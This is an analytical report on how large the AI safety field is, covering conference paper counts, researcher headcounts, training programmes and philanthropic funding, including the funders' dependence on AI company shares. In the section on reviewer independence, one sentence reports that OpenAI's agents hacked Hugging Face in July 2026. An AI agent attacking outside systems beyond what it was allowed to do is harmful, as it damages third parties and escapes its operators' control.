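| Organisation | Safety papers it led | Safety papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | – |
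| Mila | 46 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | – | 74 |
| Anthropic | – | 51 |

MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, led the most papers, while staff from the big companies appear on the most. Google DeepMind led 42 of the 107 papers on which its staff appear. Company researchers often mentor or co-author work that someone else leads, so the first column understates their influence on the conference literature.

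The first column is also not quite fair to companies. A company counts as the leader only if its own authors lead the paper, so one DeepMind author among several from universities is not enough. But a training programme can count as the host if the paper only acknowledges it. The researchers were deliberately lenient with non-commercial organisations, and they say they credited some papers to Mila only because a Mila member had co-authored or mentored them. Under equal rules, DeepMind would probably be first in both columns.

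MATS, one of the groups that led the most safety papers at these conferences, led only about 2% of them, so this literature does not depend on any one group.

Funding is more concentrated. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, in 120 papers. The next most thanked philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, in 8. Acknowledgements don't show how large a grant was, and authors may not mention a funder that pays for their organisation's general costs. Still, 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, and most safety papers at the conferences have no visible link to the philanthropists who supported the early field.

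### What the conferences leave out

The count includes only accepted papers. In 2026, ICML alone received about 18,100 submissions that it did not accept. If safety made up the same share of these as of the accepted papers, about 1,500 were on safety. Many will appear at a later conference and be counted then, so adding them now would count some work twice.

Reviewers' preferences can also change the share, even if researchers' interests stay the same:

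share of accepted papers = share of submissions × (acceptance rate for safety papers ÷ overall acceptance rate)

Suppose reviewers accepted safety papers at half the usual rate in 2019 and accept them at twice the usual rate now. Even this extreme change would multiply safety's share of accepted papers by only four, so a 25-fold rise would still require safety's share of submissions to grow about sixfold.

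More importantly, the researchers point out that their totals leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research. An earlier collection of alignment research held 707 full-length papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment. Posts are often much shorter than papers, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a count without the forum would miss many of the field's arguments.

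The conferences leave out more of the work on some safety topics than on others. Only 9 of the 2,328 conference papers deal with AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even against a model that is trying to get round them. Counting only conference papers therefore understates the amount of work on AI control.

Other counts cover some of the missing material. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety? (2026)* compares the amount of safety research AI companies publish with their reputations for taking safety seriously. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes another database built with a language model's help. Its author started with papers and was still working out how to include forum and blog posts, which are harder to sort because casual comments and serious research can appear on the same site.

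The missing work affects the trend as well as the total. If researchers who used to post their results on a forum now send them to ICML, the conference count rises even though they do the same amount of research. Some of this has surely happened as the subject became respectable. The researchers who compiled the figures recommend reading them as a record of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, rather than as a measure of the whole field. Under that reading, a move from forums to conferences is part of what the figures are meant to measure.

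## Estimates of how many people work on AI safety

Most safety papers at the big conferences in 2026 had no visible link to a safety organisation or funder, so the people who do this research are hard to count. The best-known figures come from Stephen McAleese, who lists organisations that work on AI safety and adds up estimates of how many people at each do that work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time researchers count as one), up from about 400 in 2022.

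### How McAleese counted

McAleese found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites. To estimate the FTEs at each one, he looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess. His 2022 method was much the same, except that he also asked some organisations directly and added about 80 researchers, including independent ones, whom he found through their posts on the Alignment Forum.

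| Type of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | about 300 | about 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | about 100 | about 500 | 71% |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | 40% |

The last column follows from the two counts. Technical research doubled in three years, for example, and (600 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 26%.

The 2025 list also gives a rough idea of what technical staff work on. Interpretability organisations have 122 of the 604 technical FTEs, and the three evaluation organisations (AISI, METR and Apollo Research, all dating from 2023) have 100. But McAleese gives each organisation only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count towards interpretability and none of Google DeepMind's do.

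### Why the growth rate is uncertain

McAleese's two counts imply technical growth of 26% a year, but he reports 21% because he fitted an exponential curve to yearly totals going back to 2010. He reconstructed these totals from the 2025 list. They rose only from 50 to 56 FTEs between 2010 and 2015, then grew by about 27% a year until 2025, so a single curve through both periods gives a rate in between.

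The reconstruction is seriously flawed because it assumes that each organisation always had its present number of staff, as McAleese confirmed when a reader questioned the figure for 2015. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The reader, who was around in 2015, would have guessed that the whole field had at most 30 people then, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

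Inflating the early years makes the curve too flat. It also means that no organisation in the data ever hires anyone, so all the growth comes from new organisations. In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. The 2025 list includes founding years, so anyone can work out the totals under both assumptions:

| | Staff constant since founding | Staff growing steadily from one person |
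|---|---|---|
| FTEs in 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| FTEs in 2022 | 386 | 158 |
| FTEs in 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Growth per year, 2022–2025 | 16% | 56% |

The same list is therefore compatible with growth of 16% or 56% a year, depending on an assumption about hiring that nobody has checked. Assuming steady growth gives a believable total for 2015 but only 158 for 2022, well below the roughly 220 FTEs that McAleese counted at listed organisations that year. Many of these organisations evidently hired quickly at first.

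Comparing the two actual counts avoids this problem, but they cover slightly different groups of people. The 2022 count included the 80 researchers from outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 count includes almost no such researchers. Excluding them, technical FTEs grew by about 40% a year. But the 2025 list has 39 technical organisations founded by 2022, while the 2022 list had only about 20. McAleese probably overlooked some of the others in 2022, and adding them later exaggerates the growth. These two errors have opposite effects, so "roughly doubled in three years" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

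The longer list also makes it harder to test McAleese's 2022 forecast. His old curve, which grew by 28% a year, predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later counted. That is a good result for a three-year forecast, but some of the shortfall may come from organisations that already existed in 2022 and were missing from his earlier list.

The figures for non-technical staff are weaker. McAleese fitted a straight line to them and reports growth of about 30% a year, but a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth rate isn't constant. Some of the increase is surely real, since the European AI Office, the governance staff of Britain's AISI and its American counterpart together account for 85 FTEs, and none of these bodies existed in 2022.

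Other increases probably come from generous counting. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence about 4 FTEs in 2022 and 25 in 2025. Sean, who works there, objected in the comments that perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work is relevant to risks from advanced AI, which would make the figure about 6. He expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes and asked why the list included staff from Google DeepMind but not from other AI companies. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction at each organisation, that he could lower the centre's, and that he would add more companies. The published list now includes OpenAI's governance staff but not Anthropic's, and still gives the centre 25 FTEs.

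### People outside the listed organisations

Ben, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, objected that McAleese had actually estimated the number of people working at AI safety organisations. This leaves out some academics who work on safety more or less full-time without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. It also includes people at those organisations who don't work on safety, but Ben expected the omissions to matter more. McAleese agreed that he was using the organisations as a proxy for the field. He had already suspected, in a comment on the earlier forum discussion *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that safety work was growing faster in universities than in new organisations.

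Ben also thought the list undercounted the Berkeley centre, which has about 18 technical FTEs rather than 10. If McAleese had undercounted every university group on the list by as much, correcting this would add only about 100 FTEs. The groups missing from the list are a bigger problem, and Ben pointed to Chinese ones in particular. The technical list has one Chinese group, at Peking University, while Concordia AI's July 2026 report named 28 key research groups in China.

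Another reader noticed that McAleese's totals for past years rose between the two counts, from under 50 to over 100 for 2016, and inferred that the true number today might be 50–100% higher than the estimate. But the changed assumption about hiring probably explains the rise, since the 2025 list gives only about 34 FTEs for 2016 if we assume steady growth from one person.

Broader definitions give much larger totals. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online overview of the field, cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that several thousand people, including researchers at universities and the big AI companies, work on major risks from AI. By spring 2026 nobody had published a comparable count for that year.

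### Safety teams at AI companies

McAleese's technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. He estimated some of these from the companies' research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that work on safety or interpretability full-time. Readers found the numbers surprisingly small, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the leading AI companies had 373 safety staff, or 3.4% of their employees, including about 200 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is 13 times McAleese's. This gap is more likely due to different definitions than to OpenAI hiring more safety researchers in the months between the two estimates. Olson did not define "safety" roles, and the term can cover people who write policy or deal with abusive users as well as alignment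 researchers.

The companies could settle the matter by publishing their own figures. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and sent them a survey with a section on safety practices and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, one of the four that didn't reply.

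Safety teams can also shrink while the field grows. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) had left. If they all found safety jobs elsewhere, a count of the whole field would not show their departure.

### Training programmes

Training programmes publish more detailed figures than employers do. The mentoring programme MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

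| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or research group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Of the 126, 108 accepted, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, which gives a higher number for the final stage (1,059).

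MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025, when it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Those figures imply about 2,300 applicants in 2025, close to the number in 2026, so the slightly higher acceptance rate in 2026 seems to come from extra places. MATS announced room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in *Summer 2026*, and has since moved to three cohorts a year.

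Other programmes are about as selective. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites acceptance rates of around 3–10% at selective full-time programmes and about 1.6% at Anthropic's fellowship, which had over 2,000 applicants. But *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for everyone working in AI safety a year earlier.

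Some of these people appear more than once. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. About 11% did another one afterwards, which suggests that a first fellowship doesn't always lead straight to a job.

Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. He judged this quickly and without a formal definition, and he could include only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS has also claimed 80% for alumni who finished before 2025, and its website now gives 75% for those who finished before 2026. Over 40% of Anthropic's first group of fellows later joined the company full-time.

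High placement rates don't prove that a programme made the field larger because, as Thomas-Walters argues, a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't have entered it anyway and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good. In a survey of MATS alumni with a 46% response rate, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that committed might well have found another way in. In a later MATS survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, which adds to what the field can do, and 30 with strengthening their CV, which may only move them ahead of other applicants.

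Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. The proposed remedy is to compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. The two groups should be about equally able, so a difference in their careers eighteen months later would probably be due to the programme. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would need to combine their data.

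One commenter objected that a few outstanding fellows, who are far above the cutoff, may account for most of a programme's impact. Thomas-Walters replied that those fellows are also the most likely to have found safety work without help. Both points seem right, so such a study would be more useful for deciding whether to add places than whether a programme should exist.

### Is talent the limit?

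MATS describes reducing the risks from unaligned AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. The strong form of this claim is that the field lacks suitable people rather than money to pay them.

The admission figures don't support this for newcomers. Many of the 2,077 applicants whom MATS turned down for summer 2026 may have been unsuitable, but mentors and research groups ranked 189 people and only 126 received offers. MATS put the other 63 on a waiting list. But a commenter who works with ML4Good, another training programme, pointed out that a course can have more places than applicants who meet its minimum standard.

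Ryan Kidd of MATS gave a different explanation in reply to Thomas-Walters, writing that "strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows". People willing to mentor aren't especially rare, since 115 applied to MATS for summer 2025, about twice as many as it used. Mentor numbers are also growing faster than fellow numbers, from 57 mentors for 98 fellows in 2025 to a planned 100 for 120 in 2026. But Kidd was writing about quality, and these figures don't show how many of the rejected applicants would have been good mentors.

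The evidence of a shortage is stronger for experienced people. A 2026 review that Thomas-Walters cites found that the field lacks enough senior mentors, experienced managers and people who can assess grants. Pay is consistent with this. A summer fellow at MATS receives a stipend of $19,200, while a new MATS residency for researchers who can direct their own work pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to Larkin.

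The admission figures can't rule out a shortage of money, because more money could pay for more places and more jobs afterwards. Employers would have to provide better evidence, such as how long vacancies stay open, how many people apply for each job, and why searches fail. Thomas-Walters suggested collecting these data and had found no public test of the claim. Until someone collects them, the large number of fellows finishing each year is a reason to doubt that training more beginners is the field's most urgent need.

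## Philanthropic grant records

Grants pay for many of the people and programmes in those headcounts. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, most organisations on its job board depend largely on grants. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and one funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

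### How a yearly total is built

Some large funders publish databases that list each grant's recipient, amount and purpose. A researcher can estimate a year's total by picking out the grants for AI safety, assigning each to a year and adding them up. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* took this approach. The total depends on what the researcher counts as safety, which year they assign a multi-year grant to, how they treat money that one funder passes to another, and how many grants are missing from the databases.

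Funders' own categories don't reliably show which grants are for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* grant pays for events and fellowships for people working on AI safety, but Open Philanthropy files it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a total of only the grants filed under AI would leave it out. Other grants are borderline, such as the roughly $829,000 Open Philanthropy gave a German university for a test of whether language-model agents can solve structural problems in organic chemistry. That test could be an evaluation of a dangerous ability or an ordinary scientific benchmark. How the largest grants are classified affects the total most, because Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 but the average was $1.67 million.

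Multi-year grants make the yearly totals jump because the overview counts the full amount in the year of the award. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant of $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, adds $11 million to 2021 and nothing to the next four years. Spreading it evenly would add $2.2 million to each of the five years. The counting method matters more now that grants are larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these grants add about $138 million to commitments but, if spread evenly, only about $58 million to a single year's budgets.

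Donations that a recipient saves for later are an extreme case. The Future of Life Institute received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, which the overview leaves out of its chart. Counting it would make 2021 look better for the field than any other year before 2026. But one reader thought the institute would spend far less than $30 million in 2024.

Money passed between funders can be counted twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and gave about $4.3 million to AI safety. The overview therefore removes Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund from its total. Without this step, the error in 2023 would have been at most 4% of the roughly $80 million from the three largest grant programmes, but it could grow as more organisations pass money on. For example, BlueDot Impact, a training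 organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, began making its own grants in 2026.

Unpublished grants are a bigger problem. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. The public database generally omits their grants, and Alexander Berger, the chief executive, was considering dropping the database. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that these donors gave over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total of just over $1 billion. Both shares cover all causes, so the share for AI safety could be quite different. But if other donors' share keeps rising, outside counts will miss more of the growth in funding.

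### The totals since 2017

The best-known figures come from several people with different definitions:

| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million | All AI safety spending | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Spending by effective altruists | 80,000 Hours, using Open Philanthropy's database |
| 2023 | about $46 million | Open Philanthropy only | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
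| 2024 | $63.6 million | Open Philanthropy only | The same overview |
| 2024 | $168 million | Open Philanthropy's technical safety, security and field-building work | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same work under the new name | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | over $400 million | Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | 80,000 Hours, from an unpublished figure |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | The same work as the $351 million | Coefficient Giving |

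The first two rows are meant to cover a whole group of donors and the others cover one funder, so comparing 2017 with 2025 leaves out what other funders gave in 2025. The two figures for 2024 create a much larger error in the other direction.

### How much of the jump is a wider definition

Coefficient Giving's own figures show that its giving doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Comparing $63.6 million for 2024 with $400 million for 2025 would wrongly suggest that it rose more than sixfold.

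The apparent increase is about $336 million, of which $183 million is growth within the funder's own series. The other $153 million, or about 45%, arises because the starting figure is an outside count and the ending figure is from the funder.

Definitions explain only part of the $153 million. Other donors supplied 15% of the funder's money overall in 2024. If they supplied the same share of its AI money, about $25 million of the $168 million would have been missing from the public database. Some grants also appear in the database long after staff approve them. Field-building is probably a large part of the rest, because it includes courses, fellowships and groups like the one in Cambridge.

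A still narrower definition counts only technical safety research, for which the database listed $28 million in 2024 grants by late October. The same funder's total for 2024 is therefore $28 million, $63.6 million or $168 million, depending on the definition and the date of the count.

The increase from $351 million to over $1 billion is more reliable, since both figures come from Coefficient Giving and seem to cover the same work. However, they are commitments, and some of the money will pay for research in 2027 or later. One grant of $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is almost as large as everything the funder committed in 2024. Field budgets are therefore likely to grow more slowly in 2026 than commitments have, and to keep growing afterwards even if new commitments level off.

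### The FTX shock

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX created its Future Fund in February 2022. By August, the fund had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects, according to the overview. That was 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in all of 2023. The fund gave the research group Ought $5 million for an AI research assistant and AI Impacts $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and the fund shut down.

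The bankruptcy also made the fund's records misleading. Many recipients had to return money donated after 11 August, so the overview excludes grants made after the start of that month. Even $32 million may be too high, because FTX may never have paid some of the grants it announced.

People in effective altruism had expected FTX to give several hundred million dollars a year across all their causes. FTX's collapse left a sizable gap in funding for work on AI risks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. Open Philanthropy was poorly placed to fill it because its own available assets had fallen by half before recovering half of the loss.

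Other donors filled part of the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $18 million in 2022 and about $30 million to AI safety in 2023. But by mid-2023, some alignment grantmakers said they were short of money, after years of being short of good projects. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme with about $5 million to give, received about 600 applications.

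FTX's rise and fall make any growth rate that starts or ends in 2022 unreliable. A count that includes the FTX Future Fund can show total funding falling in 2023, while a count of SFF grants alone shows rapid growth.

### Expected giving in 2026

Estimates for the main funders suggest that the total will more than triple in 2026:

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
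| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30 million | about $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Smaller funders | about $30 million | at least $50 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

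Some of the 2026 figures are simple extrapolations. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, listed a running total of $89 million on its website at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. Doubling the $177 million difference gives about $350 million for the year.

Longview's forecast assumes that the second half of the year will be like the first, which is unreliable when a few large gifts make up most of the total. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Multiplying that month by twelve would give $4.2 billion for the year, about four times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit. Longview's running total could also have risen because staff added older gifts. The forecast suggests that giving has grown several-fold, but its second digit means very little.

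The OpenAI Foundation's figure depends more on definitions. The foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and it plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The $250 million estimate is the quarter of that meant for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Much of this would not count as AI safety under the overview's narrow definition.

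SFF's grants have grown far less, from about $30 million in 2023 to $35 million in 2025, so its share of funding has fallen sharply.

### Weiss-Blatt's tally

Critics of the field add up the same money for a different purpose. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune (2025). He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology culture researcher who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of disaster from AI. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.879 billion, including both money already given and money that funders expect to give.

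The funders' own figures for past and expected giving add up to a similar total. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants came to about $336 million before 2024 and $168 million for 2024. Adding the $550 million from all funders for 2025 and the $1.8 billion expected for 2026 gives a little over $2.8 billion. This omits most other funders' grants before 2025 and the $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received.

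Weiss-Blatt's total is therefore plausible in size. But nearly two-thirds of the sum from the funders' figures is for 2026, and recipients will spend some of that in later years. Much of the money also pays for technical research, so $2.879 billion overstates what critics of AI companies have already spent on influencing the public. Sacks's claim would also require evidence that the grants caused the distrust.

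80,000 Hours estimates that donors had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026. This is a loose upper limit, based partly on Coefficient Giving having given over $6 billion to all causes, with less than half going to AI safety. The estimate would still be correct if the total were half that limit.

### Fortunes that depend on AI

Much of the expected new money would come from the AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had filed for a stock market listing by 27 October 2026. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that it had listed by 26 November.

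Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI going public would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Berger what this would mean for American giving. Berger's answer of around $40 billion a year assumes that donors spend 10% of the assets annually:

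$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion

The assumption may be too generous. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* argues that the new donors will behave much like earlier ones and give at close to the minimum rate. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, and giving at that rate would lower the forecast to $18.5 billion.

These forecasts cover all charitable causes. If donors gave $37 billion a year and 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion, slightly more than all funders together expect to give in 2026. But nobody knows what the actual share will be, and employees of AI companies have other interests too. Fortune (2026) describes a farm animal campaign that raised $2.3 million and whose organisers held dinners for staff at AI companies, including OpenAI. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving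 had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. Their gifts will also be hard to count afterwards, since individuals don't publish grant databases.

Money that donors hold as shares can lose value before they give it away. If a foundation has 60% of its assets in AI companies and their shares fall by 80%, it loses 48% of its assets even if its other investments hold their value. Chen asks how likely such a fall in share prices is within two years. One commenter passed on a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and employees of the AI companies have much of their wealth tied to AI.

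Share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. These falls are far smaller than the crash Chen describes, and they don't show how much any donor lost. But they make forecasts from the summer less reliable, because those forecasts relied on company valuations from before the falls.

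Large losses do not necessarily reduce grants immediately. After its assets fell by half, Open Philanthropy still planned to increase its giving to all causes from $650 million to $700 million in 2023. A foundation with enough money for many years can wait for prices to recover, but an employee who has promised to donate unsold shares may have less to give if their value falls.

Another commenter on Chen's questions suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That argument works if share prices fall because the technology has stopped improving. But if they fall because investors worry about debt or poor returns while models continue to improve, safety groups would have less money for an equally urgent problem. According to Reuters, both worries were among those behind the November falls.

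The same dependence raises doubts about whether outside reviewers are independent of AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI then brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value.

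Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures' stake in the company rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass concludes that the evaluation organisation METR is effectively on Anthropic's payroll because the same donors support METR's funders. The figures are unconfirmed. If they are right, a donor's gain from Anthropic's success is a conflict of interest, but it would take separate evidence to show that METR had softened an assessment.

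Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That doesn't address the concern about shares. Publishing the size of the holding and naming who decides on grants to groups that evaluate the company would address it better.

### Whether a few funders steer the research

Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the funding in the 2025 estimates. The staff of a funder that large may decide what the field studies, regardless of what researchers think is most important.

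The clearest example is evaluation. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, invited proposals for better tests of what language-model agents can do, and in 2024 its technical team spent about $25 million on such projects, according to Berger. This one invitation changed most of the technical work it funded. By late October, the database listed $28 million in technical grants, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Other technical grants were down by about 80% from 2022, though this exaggerates the fall because the year had two months left and the database did not yet list every approved grant.

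In 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a broader invitation, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months for work in a list of research areas that its staff had drawn up with technical advisers. Researchers could still choose a topic and a method, but those whose work was not on the list had a reason to switch to a listed area.

Coefficient Giving also helps to create organisations that it thinks are missing. A typical grant needs the active approval of only two people, which has made grantmaking much faster but gives fewer people a chance to object. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute.

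According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological study, the Future Fund's grants had a less direct kind of influence by strengthening the AI safety community and its effect on how outsiders think about AI. The study treats the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a computer science student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company because of what people on the forums say about doing good, and then read and discuss safety papers there.

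If this account is right, donors can influence research without choosing its conclusions, because they pay for the places where newcomers learn which questions matter. But the study also reports that the community remained strong after FTX collapsed. One donor's money therefore can't explain the community's survival, though the remaining donors may have helped.

Funders' staff reply that they are less powerful than their budgets suggest. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that it had funded too little technical work. He said this was because it was hard to hire people to assess grants, and that searches for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. On this view, the supply of good proposals limits what the funder can support. However, researchers tend to propose what they expect a funder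 to support, so a shortage of proposals on a topic is weak evidence that nobody wants to study it.

Another defence is that philanthropy funds work that nobody else would. Berger argued to Smith that governments move too slowly, that companies shouldn't regulate themselves, and that Redwood would not exist without donors. This is a good reason for philanthropic funding, but it doesn't explain why so much of it should come from one organisation.

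The funder's influence also varies across the field. Only about 5% of safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences acknowledge Open Philanthropy, so it is very unlikely to choose most of their topics directly. It has the most power over nonprofits and training programmes, which often have few other sources of money. Donors can also overrule grantmakers. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, notes that Good Ventures stopped funding some areas that Open Philanthropy had supported.

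Researchers disagree about how the incentives affect their work. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, argues that jobs and funding discourage ambitious projects. In a reply, a researcher who posts as Buck said that ambition had probably done harm in interpretability by attracting people who could have done more useful work and encouraging them to overclaim. Both want the mix of research to change, but a funder that followed Braun's advice might well pay for projects that Buck would reject.

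Such disagreements are hard to settle because funders rarely learn whether a grant reduced risk. Campos and Schiff, in *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, list the lack of feedback loops among the sector's main difficulties. A safety funder that chooses the wrong topic may see a steady supply of papers and no sign of a mistake. Having several funders with different views offers some protection against such mistakes. SFF's main donor, for instance, favours off-switches, speed limits for AI and certification of data centres, which are very different from benchmarks for language models.

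New money from AI companies could add to that variety, but only if the donors decide independently what to fund. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and Smith expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new giving. If hundreds of new donors followed the same few advisers, funding would grow without becoming much more diverse.

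## Spending by companies, governments and universities

Grant databases leave out the safety work that AI companies, governments and universities pay for themselves. Companies rarely publish a safety budget. Governments publish budgets, but often only for AI as a whole, and a university may pay a professor's salary without recording how much of the work concerns safety. Estimates of this spending therefore depend far more on assumptions than grant totals do.

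### Why company spending is hard to see

One project can serve both safety and product quality. Training a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers makes it less likely to help with dangerous requests, and also makes it a better product. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists OpenAI's invention of this method among the companies' contributions to safety, but the cost could equally be counted as product development.

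Outside analysts have little data on how much AI companies spend on safety. Epoch AI divides the companies' spending into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators, none of which is a safety budget. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, an online reference page, puts safety at 5–8% of Anthropic's costs, or $400–700 million a year, and at 1–3% of its competitors' costs. These figures are little more than guesses, because there are no published budgets to check them against.

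Another approach is to look at what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for safety. But commenters pointed out that the analysis missed a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. They also noted that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so outsiders can't tell what fraction of all their research is about safety.

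### The $32 million estimate

McAleese, who also made the best-known headcounts, estimated company spending when Anthropic had only 164 employees. He asked what the companies' safety teams would cost if they were separate nonprofits:

yearly cost = people on the safety team × average salary × 2

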